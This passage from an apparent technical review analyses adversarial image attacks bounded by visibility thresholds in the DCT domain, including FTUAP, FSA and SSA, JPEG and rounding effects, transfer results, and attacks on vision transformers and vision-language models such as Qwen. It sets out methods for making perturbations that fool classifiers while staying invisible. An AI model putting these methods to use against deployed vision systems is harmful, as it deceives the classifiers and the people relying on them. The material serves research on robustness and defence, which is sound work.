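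The inverse DCT can produce pixel values below 0 or above 255, and software clips them to the valid range. Clipping brings each affected pixel closer to its original value, so it reduces the squared error and never violates a pixel bound, but it can push the change in a DCT coefficient past that coefficient's bound.

If an attacker changes the (7,7) coefficient of a pure white block, with every pixel at 255, by the one-JND limit of 34.4, clipping keeps half of the pixels at 255 while the other half darken. This reduces the (7,7) change to 17.2 and lowers the flat coefficient, which the attacker didn't change, by 14.1. That drop is still below the flat coefficient's threshold of 17.3. If all 64 coefficients change by their limits and the pixel changes follow a bell curve, clipping darkens the block by 4.7 levels on average. The flat coefficient then drops by about 37, more than twice its threshold.

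An attacker can fix this by alternately clipping the pixels and the coefficients. Both sets of permitted images are convex, and the original image belongs to both, so the process converges to an image that satisfies all the limits.

Rounding to whole grey levels is harder to undo. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced a well-known attack that looks for very small perturbations, ignores the whole-number requirement while computing the perturbation and rounds at the end. It reports that rounding has little effect on attacks that change pixels by 10% of their range, but too large an effect to ignore when the changes are smaller.

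Frequency limits can be small enough for the problem to arise. Suppose the attacker changes only the (1,3) coefficient of a plain block, by its threshold of 3.16. No pixel changes by more than 0.76 levels. After rounding, 16 pixels have changed by a full level and the other 48 are unchanged, so the coefficient has changed by 3.28, slightly more than the limit. Rounding would erase any change to this coefficient smaller than 2.08, about two-thirds of the threshold.

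In a block where many coefficients change at once, rounding behaves more like random noise. An error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels, and the orthonormal DCT gives each coefficient an error with the same standard deviation. This is 9% of the smallest threshold, so rounding matters little for ordinary one-JND limits. If an attacker divided the limits by 15 to allow for pooling, the (1,3) limit would be 0.21, and rounding alone would exceed it nearly half the time.

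Some attacks choose whether to round each pixel up or down so that the image still fools the classifier. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient for this, and *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) searches for a good combination of whole numbers close to the pixels' ideal values. When a pixel can be rounded either way, its error can approach a full grey level. In the worst case, these errors would shift the (1,3) coefficient by 6.6, about twice its threshold, so the attacker would need to check the frequency limits again after rounding.

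Some blocks of rounded JPEG coefficients can't come from any block of whole-number pixels, while others can come from several. *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (Levecque, Butora and Bas, 2024) studies this at JPEG's highest quality setting. Editing coefficients directly in a file may create a block that no pixels could produce, which an analyst can treat as a sign of tampering.

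### Resizing and colour

Enlarging a picture can make a perturbation visible, because the thresholds depend on display size. When the width and height are doubled, the Ahumada–Peterson threshold for coefficient (7,7) falls from 34.4 to 6.4, so a change equal to the old threshold is 5.4 times the new one. This matters because the high-frequency coefficients hold more than half of the permitted energy.

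Shrinking the image has the opposite effect. Halving the width and height by averaging each group of 2×2 pixels removes 99.9% of the energy per pixel from the pattern (7,7), but only 4% from (0,1). A classifier that shrinks its input this way would receive little of a perturbation made mostly of fine patterns.

Colour complicates the bound because limits on red, green and blue are not limits on the signals that the visual system uses. Ahumada and colleagues convert each error into a luminance, a red–green and a blue signal, and call it visible if any of the three exceeds its threshold. On the monitor in their example, if a flat change to all three colour values just reaches the luminance threshold, the same change to red alone produces 20% of the luminance threshold and 30% of the red–green threshold. The change to red is therefore less visible, and if it were made larger, a viewer would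 notice it first as a tint.

Watson's 1994 paper also pools the errors over the three perceptual channels. With an exponent of 4 and one JND in every channel, the pooled error rises from 15 to about 20. Equal limits on red, green and blue would not normally produce equal errors in the perceptual channels, so the total depends on how the three colours change together.

### JPEG compression

JPEG's rounding changes a coefficient by at most half its quantisation step $q$, so a designer who wants every error to stay within the threshold $t$ sets

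$$q=2t .$$

The matrix that Deng and Karam print for $\lambda=2$ could serve as such a table. Now suppose that an attacker changes a coefficient by $\delta$ before compression. If the original coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the change carries it across a boundary with probability

$$\Pr(\text{moves to another step})=\min\left(1,\frac{|\delta|}{q}\right).$$

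For a change of one JND, $\delta=t=q/2$, so JPEG erases the change half of the time and enlarges it to a full step, or two JNDs, the other half. The average change is still $t$, but the average squared change is $\tfrac12(2t)^2=2t^2$, so compression doubles the energy of the difference between the clean and the perturbed image, on average. A change of two JNDs always moves the coefficient by exactly one step.

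The assumption about the original coefficient is reasonable when the coefficient varies over many quantization steps, as coefficients for coarse patterns often do, but it fails for fine patterns in smooth areas, where most coefficients are close to zero. If the original coefficient is exactly zero, JPEG erases any change smaller than $q/2$, which includes every change below one JND.

The next table applies the formula to the default brightness table in the JPEG standard, which common software uses at quality 50.

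| Coefficient | One-JND change | Default step | Chance of moving to another step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,1) | 12.2 | 11 | 100% |
| (1,3) | 3.2 | 19 | 17% |
| (4,4) | 8.0 | 68 | 12% |
| (7,7) | 34.4 | 99 | 35% |

The chances for (4,4) and (7,7) are probably too high for most photographs, because so many of their coefficients are near zero.

Liu and colleagues turned quantisation into a defence, which compresses images before the classifier sees them. They noticed that a single round of compression can make a perturbation stronger if the original coefficient lies close to a rounding boundary. Their remedy is to compress the clean image as well, for example in the camera, so that every coefficient starts at a multiple of $q$. If an attacker then adds a perturbation, a second compression with the same steps removes it completely as long as

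$$q>2|\Delta_k| .$$

A uniform pixel bound gives $|\Delta_k|<8\varepsilon$, and therefore $q>16\varepsilon$. At 10 grey levels the steps would have to exceed 160, which would ruin most pictures. Against a perturbation within one JND, steps slightly above $2t$ are enough, namely 6.3 for (1,3) and 68.8 for (7,7). The frequency bound thus makes a perturbation much easier to remove, provided that the defender controls the first compression and the block grid does not move between the two compressions.

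An attacker who expects compression will move the perturbation to frequencies that survive it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this to people's photographs so that others can't use them to train deepfake generators. It reports that at JPEG quality 50, only 56.5% of high-frequency energy survives, compared with at least 95% for the flat and low-frequency patterns. The method computes gradients as if JPEG's rounding did nothing, which lets the perturbation shift towards low and middle frequencies. The experiment was a proof of concept with four images and a pixel bound of 8 levels. An attack that obeys frequency thresholds would have less freedom to make that shift, since the ten low-frequency coefficients hold only 8% of its permitted energy.

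## Universal perturbations clipped to fixed frequency thresholds

The simplest attack based on frequency thresholds computes one perturbation for all images and clips it to one table of limits. Deng and Karam started from the universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and replaced its limit of 10 grey levels per pixel with a separate limit for each DCT coefficient. They named their version frequency-tuned UAP (FTUAP).

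### How the attack works

The perturbation is a set of coefficient changes $\Delta$, with one number for each of the 64 patterns in every block and colour channel. All the changes start at zero, and the attacker then goes through the training images one at a time:

1. Add $\Delta$ to the image's coefficients, convert the result to pixels and run the classifier. If the label already differs from that of the clean image, go on to the next image.
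2. Otherwise, find the smallest further change $r$ that makes the classifier switch labels.
3. Add $r$ to $\Delta$ and clip every coefficient to its limit:

$$\Delta_{k,b}\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda t_k,\;\max(-\lambda t_k,\;\Delta_{k,b}+r_{k,b})\big).$$

Here $b$ indexes the blocks, $t_k$ is the threshold from the Ahumada–Peterson formula and $\lambda=2$. Deng and Karam made five passes through the training images for the VGG and ResNet networks and ten for the Inception networks. An inverse DCT then converts $\Delta$ into pixel changes that the attacker can add to any image.

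UAP finds $r$ with DeepFool, a method that treats the classifier as linear close to the image. Let $g$ be the score of the current label minus the score of a rival label. The label switches when $g$ reaches zero, and the shortest step to that point is

$$r=-\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|_2^2}\,\nabla g .$$

DeepFool picks the rival label that needs the shortest step and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

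Deng and Karam compute the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients, by placing the inverse DCT in front of the classifier as a fixed layer. Because the DCT is orthonormal, the shortest step in coefficients is simply the DCT of the shortest step in pixels. An attacker could therefore compute the ordinary pixel update and transform it, with the same result, so the two methods really differ only in how they clip. (This equivalence fails for attacks that take the sign of the gradient, because the signs of the coefficients and the signs of the pixels lead to different steps.)

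To confine a perturbation to certain frequencies, the attacker sets the limits for all the others to zero.

### Why every image gets the same limits

Models such as Watson's raise the thresholds in textured blocks, but a universal perturbation can't take advantage of this. Let $m_{k,b}(x)$ be the threshold of pattern $k$ in block $b$ of image $x$. If one perturbation has to respect the thresholds of every image, then

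$$|\Delta_{k,b}|\le\lambda\,\min_x m_{k,b}(x).$$

In a large collection of photographs, nearly every block position shows clear sky or a blank wall in at least one picture. Contrast masking doesn't raise the threshold in these smooth blocks, so the minimum across the collection is the base threshold, or lower if the model, like Watson's, reduces thresholds in dark blocks.

Deng and Karam use a single table of thresholds, calculated for mid-grey, at every block position. The same perturbation therefore goes into both sky and grass, and the attacker gives up the stronger changes that grass could hide. An attacker could instead use the average threshold over many images, but the perturbation would then be too strong for plain images.

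### Fooling rates by frequency band

Deng and Karam trained each perturbation on 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set and tested it on all 50,000 validation images. The classifiers were standard pretrained networks. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| Network | UAP (10 grey levels) | FTUAP, middle band | FTUAP, middle and high bands | FTUAP, all bands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
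| VGG16 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| VGG19 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 94.5 |
| ResNet50 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| ResNet152 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |

The middle band alone roughly matched or beat the pixel-bounded attack on every network. The low and high bands, each on its own, did far worse than the middle band.

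Those two failures probably have different causes. At two JNDs, the limits allow a root-mean-square (RMS) change of up to 17.9 grey levels in the high band, 13.7 in the middle band and 6.7 in the low band. The high band did poorly despite having the loosest limits, which suggests that the classifier responded weakly to fine patterns. In the low band, the tight limits alone could explain the poor result. The number of patterns may also matter, since the middle band has 44 and the others have ten each.

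Adding the low band to the other two raised the fooling rate by 1.9 to 4.2 points on five networks and by 11.4 points on Inception-v3. Part of that gain depends on doubtful thresholds, because more than four-fifths of the energy permitted in the low band belongs to the flat pattern and the two slowest fades, and the Ahumada–Peterson formula is least reliable for such coarse patterns. Changing them shifts the brightness or colour of whole blocks, which fits the false colour that Deng and Karam saw in their low-frequency examples.

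The comparison with UAP allows FTUAP a larger perturbation. UAP's RMS change is at most 10 grey levels, while FTUAP's two-JND limits allow up to 23.5. If the coefficients were uniformly distributed within those limits, the RMS change would be 13.6. Some of FTUAP's advantage may therefore come from a larger change rather than a better choice of frequencies.

Deng and Karam's rerun of UAP also differed from the original results. It did better on VGG16 and VGG19, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported 78.3% and 77.8%, but worse on ResNet152 and GoogLeNet. The shortfall was largest on GoogLeNet, where the rerun reached 69.4%, compared with original rates of at least 77.8% on every network. The two groups may have used differently trained copies of the networks, but the gap is a reason to treat the 16-point improvement on GoogLeNet with caution.

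FTUAP's results were more mixed against other published attacks. NAG, which trains a neural network to generate universal perturbations, had a reported score of 90.4% on GoogLeNet, higher than FTUAP's 85.8%, but FTUAP did better on the other four networks tested with both. Another attack, iPGD, updates the perturbation on small batches of images. When each method used 5,000 training images, average accuracy across four networks fell to 16.5% under FTUAP and 19.7% under iPGD. FTUAP lowered accuracy more than iPGD on VGG16 and ResNet152, and slightly less on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3.

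Deng and Karam judged visibility from example images, without a viewer study. They describe the perturbation in the middle and high bands as nearly imperceptible, and the full-band version as about as visible as UAP. They recommend the middle and high bands as a compromise, based on measured fooling rates and their own impression of the images.

### Transfer and defended models

Deng and Karam also tested each perturbation on networks other than the one they had computed it on. Their published averages include the source network, so they overstate transfer. The next table excludes the source network and gives the average fooling rate, in per cent, over the other four.

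| Source network | UAP | FTUAP, middle band | FTUAP, middle and high bands | FTUAP, all bands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 53.9 |
| VGG19 | 47.8 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| ResNet50 | 54.1 | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| ResNet152 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 48.4 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 55.8 |
| All 20 pairs | 50.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 59.2 |

The version without low frequencies was weaker on every source network, but it transferred slightly better than the full-band version from four of the five. The low-frequency changes apparently depended on quirks of the source network that most of the others did not share. Transfer also depended heavily on how similar the networks were. The full-band perturbation computed on VGG16 fooled the closely related VGG19 on 84.7% of images, but ResNet152 on only 38.3%.

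A further test used a defence that Karam had developed with Tejas Borkar and Felix Heide. The defence repairs a network's internal features after a universal perturbation has distorted them. Borkar ran the test. The table gives the percentage of images that the defended networks classified correctly.

| Defended network | No attack | UAP | FTUAP, all bands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 66.3 | 62.5 | 51.1 |
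| ResNet152 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 67.8 | 65.5 | 58.4 |

FTUAP weakened the defence but did not break it. The largest drop in accuracy was 15 points, on VGG16. If the defence had learned mainly from pixel-bounded perturbations, a perturbation with a different frequency distribution would be harder for it to repair.

### Where the thresholds hold the attack back

In Deng and Karam's histograms, the full-band perturbation's values cluster at their limits for low frequencies but not for high ones. They take this as a sign that larger low-frequency changes would help the attack.

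For patterns with tight limits, the pile-up is only weak evidence that the attack would benefit from larger changes. At two JNDs, coefficient (0,3) may change by only 7.8, while (7,7) may change by 68.8, so updates of equal size would push (0,3) to its limit much sooner even if the classifier responded equally to both. The flat pattern (0,0) gives stronger evidence because many of its values reach their limit even though that limit, 34.6, is one of the loosest in the table. This suggests that the attack would benefit from larger shifts in the brightness and colour of whole blocks.

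Pixel changes from the low-band perturbation fall in a narrow range near zero, as expected from the small amount of energy permitted. The distribution for the high-band perturbation has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so most pixels barely change while a few change a lot.

Raising the high-frequency limits would therefore strengthen this attack only slightly. Higher low-frequency limits would help it more, but the added low-frequency changes to the image would also be the easiest to see.

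### Earlier attacks at low frequencies

Attackers used DCT frequencies before 2020, but they still measured the size of the perturbation in pixel space. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) wanted to reduce the number of queries needed to attack a model whose internals are unknown. Such attacks try random changes and keep those that help, but most don't help when there are 150,528 colour values to change.

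Guo and colleagues applied the DCT to the whole image and sampled changes only from its lowest frequencies. In a first test, random noise fooled the classifier most often when they kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, leaving 2,352 values. The finest remaining pattern fades from light to dark over about eight pixels, like the block pattern (0,1), so the noise covers only the coarsest part of what Deng and Karam call the low band.

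They then restricted two existing attacks to low frequencies. The first uses only the model's final labels. For each image, it chose how many frequencies to keep, from the lowest thirty-second to the lowest quarter in each direction. It needed about 1,000 queries for a typical image, a quarter as many as before. The second, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, needed half as many queries as before. Changes that fool the model therefore seem more common among low frequencies than in the image space as a whole. However, when Guo and colleagues limited a white-box attack to the same 2,352 values, it still succeeded on every image but with about 2.5 times the squared error. With only 147 values, the success rate dropped to 56%.

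Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the gain came only from having fewer values to search. They compared attacks that kept the same number of whole-image DCT coefficients at low, middle, high or random frequencies. The low-frequency attack always did best, so the choice of frequency mattered as well as the number of values.

However, restricting perturbations to low frequencies improved on unrestricted attacks only against defended models. Sharma and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, both alone and behind the image filters of the four best defences in a 2017 competition. The winning team's filter gave no additional protection against low-frequency perturbations. Against undefended networks, the restriction weakened white-box attacks and did not improve transfer.

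Sharma and colleagues' ranking of the bands seems to contradict Deng and Karam's, in which the middle band beat the low one. Part of the difference comes from how they define the bands. Sharma and colleagues' main low-frequency setting kept 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, which includes patterns as fine as (3,3) in an 8×8 block, whereas Deng and Karam count (1,3), (2,2) and (3,3) as middle frequencies.

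The limits also differ, because Sharma and colleagues allowed every band the same 16 grey levels per pixel, whereas the JND table gives the low band only 8% of the permitted energy. A pixel bound of 16 levels lets coefficient (1,3) change by up to 105, about 33 times its one-JND threshold. Sharma and colleagues found their low-frequency perturbations visible at that bound and took this as evidence against the max norm as a measure of visibility.

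Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, describe low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet pictures as imperceptible. Their usual bound on ImageNet was 4 grey levels, a quarter of the other group's, which may account for much of the disagreement. Both groups judged visibility by looking at examples.

### Tests on newer models

Deng and Karam tested networks from 2014 and 2015, so their scores are out of date. Later researchers have tested other universal attacks on newer architectures, but apparently not FTUAP. Deng and Karam's follow-up paper, *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020), added frequency limits to stronger baseline attacks.

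The original UAP is no longer a strong baseline. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) computed perturbations on AlexNet, an older network, and tested them on AlexNet and four other networks. UAP's fooling rate averaged 42.8%, and the paper's own method averaged 64.3%. On ResNet50, *FG-UAP* (2022) reached 96.4% without frequency thresholds, compared with 93.6% for FTUAP. A high fooling rate is therefore no longer a reason to use frequency thresholds, but they could still be justified if they made perturbations less visible at the same fooling rate.

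Universal perturbations also work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. FG-UAP fooled three sizes of the transformer DeiT on 83.5% to 92.5% of images. Universal attacks now also target models that combine images with text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a universal image perturbation with a fixed word substitution. *LAMP* (2026) reports success rates of about 70% against models that take several images at once, even when either of two defences is used.

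The frequencies most useful to an attacker may differ between architectures. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from adversarial images and then restored them step by step. The attacks relied mainly on middle and high frequencies against convolutional networks, the type that Deng and Karam attacked, but on low and middle frequencies against transformers. If this holds for large photographs, frequency thresholds would restrict attacks on transformers more than attacks on convolutional networks, because the thresholds are tightest in much of the low-to-middle range. But Chen and colleagues tested only small images, and their result for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet conflicts with that of Maiya and colleagues, who found that low and middle frequencies mattered most on that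 dataset.

Perturbing low frequencies may also help attacks transfer between architectures. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations in the compressed representation of an image-generating network, and attributes their strong transfer to the concentration of their energy at the lowest frequencies. Deng and Karam's transfer results suggest the opposite, but they limited low-frequency changes so tightly that they could hardly have seen the same effect.

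For vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, the evidence doesn't favour any one frequency band. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, changed middle or high frequencies and left out low ones because changes to them were visible. They tried up to 20 random candidates at each step and kept the one that changed the answer most. When they asked Qwen2-VL-7B how real a set of ordinary photographs looked, high-frequency changes lowered its average score from 9.2 to 8.5 out of 10, but the share it classed as real fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%.

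Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test, with access to gradients, in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They attacked the smaller model Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions about images, with a bound of 8 grey levels and a separate perturbation for each image. The attack succeeded in 79.0% of cases when confined to low frequencies, 82.3% when confined to high frequencies and 81.3% without a restriction. With 400 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

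The model's answers were also fragile enough that random noise alone changed about half of them in every band, so a strong attack had little chance to reveal a difference between frequencies. Wani and colleagues bounded the perturbation at 8 grey levels instead of using visibility thresholds. That bound lets coefficient (1,3) change by about 17 times Deng and Karam's one-JND threshold, so the result does not show whether a low-frequency attack on such a model could succeed within the JND limits.

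## Image-specific perturbations weighted by frequency thresholds

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image can exploit the extra masking in textures such as grass or gravel, whereas a universal perturbation must stay within limits that suit every image. Wang, Feng and colleagues designed an image-specific attack in 2020 called frequency structure-aware (FSA), which weights the change in each DCT coefficient by a threshold that depends on the image. Their spatial structure-aware (SSA) attack instead weights the change in each pixel using a pixel-by-pixel JND map.

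Both are add-ons to existing transfer attacks. The attack estimates a gradient on a surrogate model, and the add-on sets how far each pixel or coefficient moves.

### From a pixel gradient to a coefficient gradient

FSA converts the image to greyscale, takes the DCT of each 8×8 block and calculates the thresholds with the 2005 model by Zhang, Lin and Xue. It does this once, on the clean image, and uses the same thresholds for the red, green and blue channels.

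The attack then needs to know how the surrogate's loss $J$ changes with each coefficient. The network takes pixels as input, so ordinary software supplies the gradient $g$ with respect to the pixels. Let $D$ be the standard DCT matrix, with $c(n,k)$ in row $k$ and column $n$. A block and its coefficients are then related by

$$X=D\,x\,D^\top,\qquad x=D^\top X\,D .$$

Changing coefficient $(k_1,k_2)$ by one unit changes pixel $(n_1,n_2)$ by $c(n_1,k_1)\,c(n_2,k_2)$. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss is the sum of the effects through all 64 pixels:

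$$G(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1,n_2} g(n_1,n_2)\,c(n_1,k_1)\,c(n_2,k_2).$$

Because the transform is orthonormal, the right-hand side is the DCT of the pixel gradient $g$, so the coefficient gradient is $G=D\,g\,D^\top$. To check this for the flat pattern, suppose the gradient is $c$ at every pixel. Raising the flat coefficient by 1 raises each of the 64 pixels by 1/8, so the loss rises by $64\times c/8=8c$, which is also the flat coefficient of the gradient's DCT.

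FSA multiplies this gradient by the thresholds, entry by entry, and takes a step:

$$X_{t+1}=X_t+\frac{\beta_0}{T}\,\mathrm{JND}\odot G_t .$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\beta_0$ is the scale factor and $T$ is the maximum number of steps, which was 10 in the experiments. An inverse DCT turns the result back into pixels for the next gradient. SSA works on pixels throughout and uses only the sign of the gradient:

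$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\alpha_0}{T}\,\mathrm{JND}\odot\operatorname{sign}(g_t).$$

### A bound that the algorithm does not enforce

Wang, Feng and colleagues state their frequency constraint as $|X^*-X|\le\mathrm{JND}$, but the algorithm they print doesn't enforce it. After $T$ steps, the total change in coefficient $k$ is

$$X^*_k-X_k=\frac{\beta_0}{T}\,\mathrm{JND}_k\sum_{t}G_{t,k}.$$

The change to a coefficient stays within one threshold only if the gradients for that coefficient add up to no more than $T/\beta_0$, and the algorithm doesn't check this or clip the result. In JNDs, the change is proportional to the summed gradient, so the coefficients that affect the surrogate most go furthest beyond their thresholds.

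SSA can change a pixel by at most $\alpha_0$ times its limit, because each of the $T$ steps moves the pixel by exactly $\alpha_0/T$ of that limit, or not at all if the gradient is zero. The experiments used $\alpha_0$ from 2.2 to 2.35, so SSA exceeded the paper's stated limit of one JND, but by no more than a factor of $\alpha_0$.

The two updates solve different problems. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation within separate limits $s\cdot\mathrm{JND}_k$ would be

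$$\Delta_k=s\,\mathrm{JND}_k\operatorname{sign}(G_k),$$

which puts every coefficient at its limit. The FSA step, proportional to $\mathrm{JND}_k\,G_k$, is instead the best choice under a limit on the weighted sum $\sum_k\Delta_k^2/\mathrm{JND}_k$. Suppose the gradient is four times as large for coefficient (1,3) as for (7,7), and use Deng and Karam's thresholds of 3.2 and 34.4. With separate limits, both coefficients would change by the same number of JNDs. Under FSA, (1,3) changes by four times as many JNDs as (7,7), although its change in coefficient units is still smaller.

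The scale factors make it very unlikely that the missing sign is a misprint. With the simplest baseline attack, the paper uses $\beta_0=50$. If FSA used the sign of the gradient, that setting would allow every coefficient to change by 50 times its threshold. By Deng and Karam's table, the RMS change would be about 590 grey levels, more than twice the range of an 8-bit image. Zhang, Lin and Xue's thresholds differ from that table, but not by nearly enough to make such a perturbation "almost imperceptible", which is how the paper describes its results.

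The printed formulas have the opposite problem with the baseline attack that uses momentum. It divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. An input of 299×299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so the average entry of such a gradient is 1/268,203. The DCT can increase the sum of absolute values at most eightfold, and the momentum terms of ten steps add up to at most 55 such gradients. With $\beta_0=6$, the average change is then at most

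$$\frac{6}{10}\times55\times\frac{8}{268{,}203}\approx0.001\ \text{JND},$$

which is far too small to explain the reported success. The paper must therefore leave out some rescaling, and nobody can tell from $\beta_0$ whether its perturbations reached one threshold or ten.

The publication record doesn't supply the missing information. Wang, Feng and colleagues submitted the preprint on 30 October 2020, with no revision on record, and the bibliography dblp lists the paper only as a preprint. The group opened a code repository on 2 November 2020 and last updated it the same day. Its description is one sentence naming the paper. Wang's thesis, *Adversarial deep learning on digital media security and forensics* (2021), presents two sets of attacks that replace the usual distortion measure with perceptual models.

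An attacker who wants to keep every change within its visibility threshold can add the clipping step from Deng and Karam's attack. The published FSA results cover only weighting the gradient by those thresholds, which is a looser constraint, so they don't show how FSA would perform with clipping.

The printed stopping rule is also ambiguous. Both algorithms stop as soon as the model $f$ misclassifies the image, and the paper defines $f$ as the black-box model under attack. Under that definition, the attacker would have to see that model's prediction after every step, which an ordinary transfer attack does not require. If $f$ is instead the surrogate, the loop would often stop after a step or two, because a model is easy to fool with full access to its gradients. The paper gives no stopping rule for the baseline attacks. If they always took all ten steps while FSA stopped early, part of FSA's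 advantage in image quality would come from taking fewer steps.

### Quality at similar success rates

Wang, Feng and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all six target models classified correctly. They added SSA and FSA to three baseline attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step.
- The momentum iterative method (MIM) takes up to ten steps and accumulates the gradients, so that one unusual gradient doesn't change the direction much.
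- The diverse inputs method (DIM) also transforms the image at random before most gradient calculations, which makes the perturbation depend less on details of the surrogate.

The baselines had a uniform limit of 14 grey levels. For SSA and FSA, the researchers chose scale factors that gave about the same average success rate as the baseline, and compared image quality. FSIMc and MS-SSIM compare the altered image with the original, and a score of 1 means no difference. NIQE measures how natural the altered image looks on its own, and lower scores mean more natural images. The last column is the average rating by ten volunteers, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

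| Attack | Scale factor | Average success (%) | FSIMc | MS-SSIM | NIQE | Mean opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | – | 27.8 | 0.762 | 0.862 | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| SSA-FGSM | 2.2 | 27.8 | 0.814 | 0.896 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| FSA-FGSM | 50 | 29.8 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 1.56 | 3.79 |
| MIM | – | 38.6 | 0.815 | 0.905 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| SSA-MIM | 2.3 | 38.8 | 0.855 | 0.927 | 2.06 | 3.17 |
| FSA-MIM | 6.0 | 39.5 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 1.57 | 3.80 |
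| DIM | – | 49.5 | 0.816 | 0.906 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| SSA-DIM | 2.35 | 50.3 | 0.851 | 0.926 | 2.11 | 3.15 |
| FSA-DIM | 6.5 | 50.5 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 1.68 | 3.58 |

FSA ranked first and SSA second on every quality measure with every baseline. With DIM, the strongest of the three baselines, SSA raised the average opinion score by one point and FSA by 1.43. The paper's title describes this improvement as "for free" because average attack success didn't fall.

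The evidence for SSA is easier to interpret than the evidence for FSA. With a uniform map, SSA becomes the ordinary sign attack, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the map. FSA with equal thresholds becomes plain gradient ascent, which doesn't take the sign of the gradient. None of the three baselines uses plain gradient ascent, so comparing FSA with them mixes the effect of the thresholds with the effect of dropping the sign.

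Dropping the sign could improve image quality without any model of vision. A sign attack pushes many pixels to the limit, whether or not they contribute much to its success. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, by Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes only the update step, adding a penalty that discourages this. With DIM at a limit of 16 grey levels, the penalty raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 26.9 to 29.1 decibels, equivalent to about 40% less squared error, while the success rate stayed at 57%. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that compares two images through the internal features of a neural network, fell by a quarter.

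Dai and colleagues kept the sign in some attacks and used no visibility thresholds, so we can't determine from their result how much each change contributed to FSA's gain. Their result does show that much of DIM's distortion is unnecessary, and that an attack can avoid some of it without using any information about human vision.

### What the average success rates hide

Three of the six targets had ordinary training. The other three had adversarial training, which includes adversarial images so that the model learns to resist them. FSA's success rates changed in opposite directions for these two groups. The next table gives the success rates with DIM, in per cent.

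| Target model | Training | DIM | SSA-DIM | FSA-DIM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-101 | ordinary | 64.2 | 62.8 | 53.0 |
| ResNet-152 | ordinary | 62.8 | 63.1 | 52.2 |
| Inception-v4 | ordinary | 73.6 | 73.7 | 60.5 |
| Inception-v3 (adv) | adversarial | 31.6 | 33.6 | 45.3 |
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | adversarial | 32.6 | 35.3 | 43.0 |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | adversarial | 32.1 | 33.4 | 49.2 |

The labels "ens3" and "ens4" refer to adversarial training with images from ensembles of three and four networks. FSA lost 13 points on Inception-v4 and gained 17 on the "ens4" model. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain either change.

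The split appeared with the other baselines too. These are the average success rates for each group of three targets:

| Baseline | Targets | Baseline alone (%) | With SSA (%) | With FSA (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | ordinary training | 33.5 | 34.5 | 28.4 |
| FGSM | adversarial training | 22.0 | 21.1 | 31.2 |
| MIM | ordinary training | 49.2 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| MIM | adversarial training | 28.0 | 28.7 | 36.7 |
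| DIM | ordinary training | 66.9 | 66.5 | 55.2 |
| DIM | adversarial training | 32.1 | 34.1 | 45.8 |

FSA matched the baselines' success rates only on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarially trained models. Against ordinary models alone, FSA-DIM produced higher-quality images than DIM but succeeded almost 12 points less often. Matching DIM there would require a larger scale factor, which would lower the quality scores. Against adversarially trained models, FSA-DIM succeeded almost 14 points more often, so a smaller factor could have produced even cleaner images. SSA's success rates, however, stayed within about two points of the baseline in both groups.

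### Possible reasons for the split

Part of the pattern arises because the researchers chose $\beta_0$ to match the average over all six targets, so any gain on one group had to come with a loss on the other. With a larger $\beta_0$, FSA-DIM might have equalled DIM on ordinary models and beaten it by even more on the other group. The result to explain is therefore the gap between the two groups, which was 35 points for DIM but only 9 for FSA-DIM, and which reversed with FGSM.

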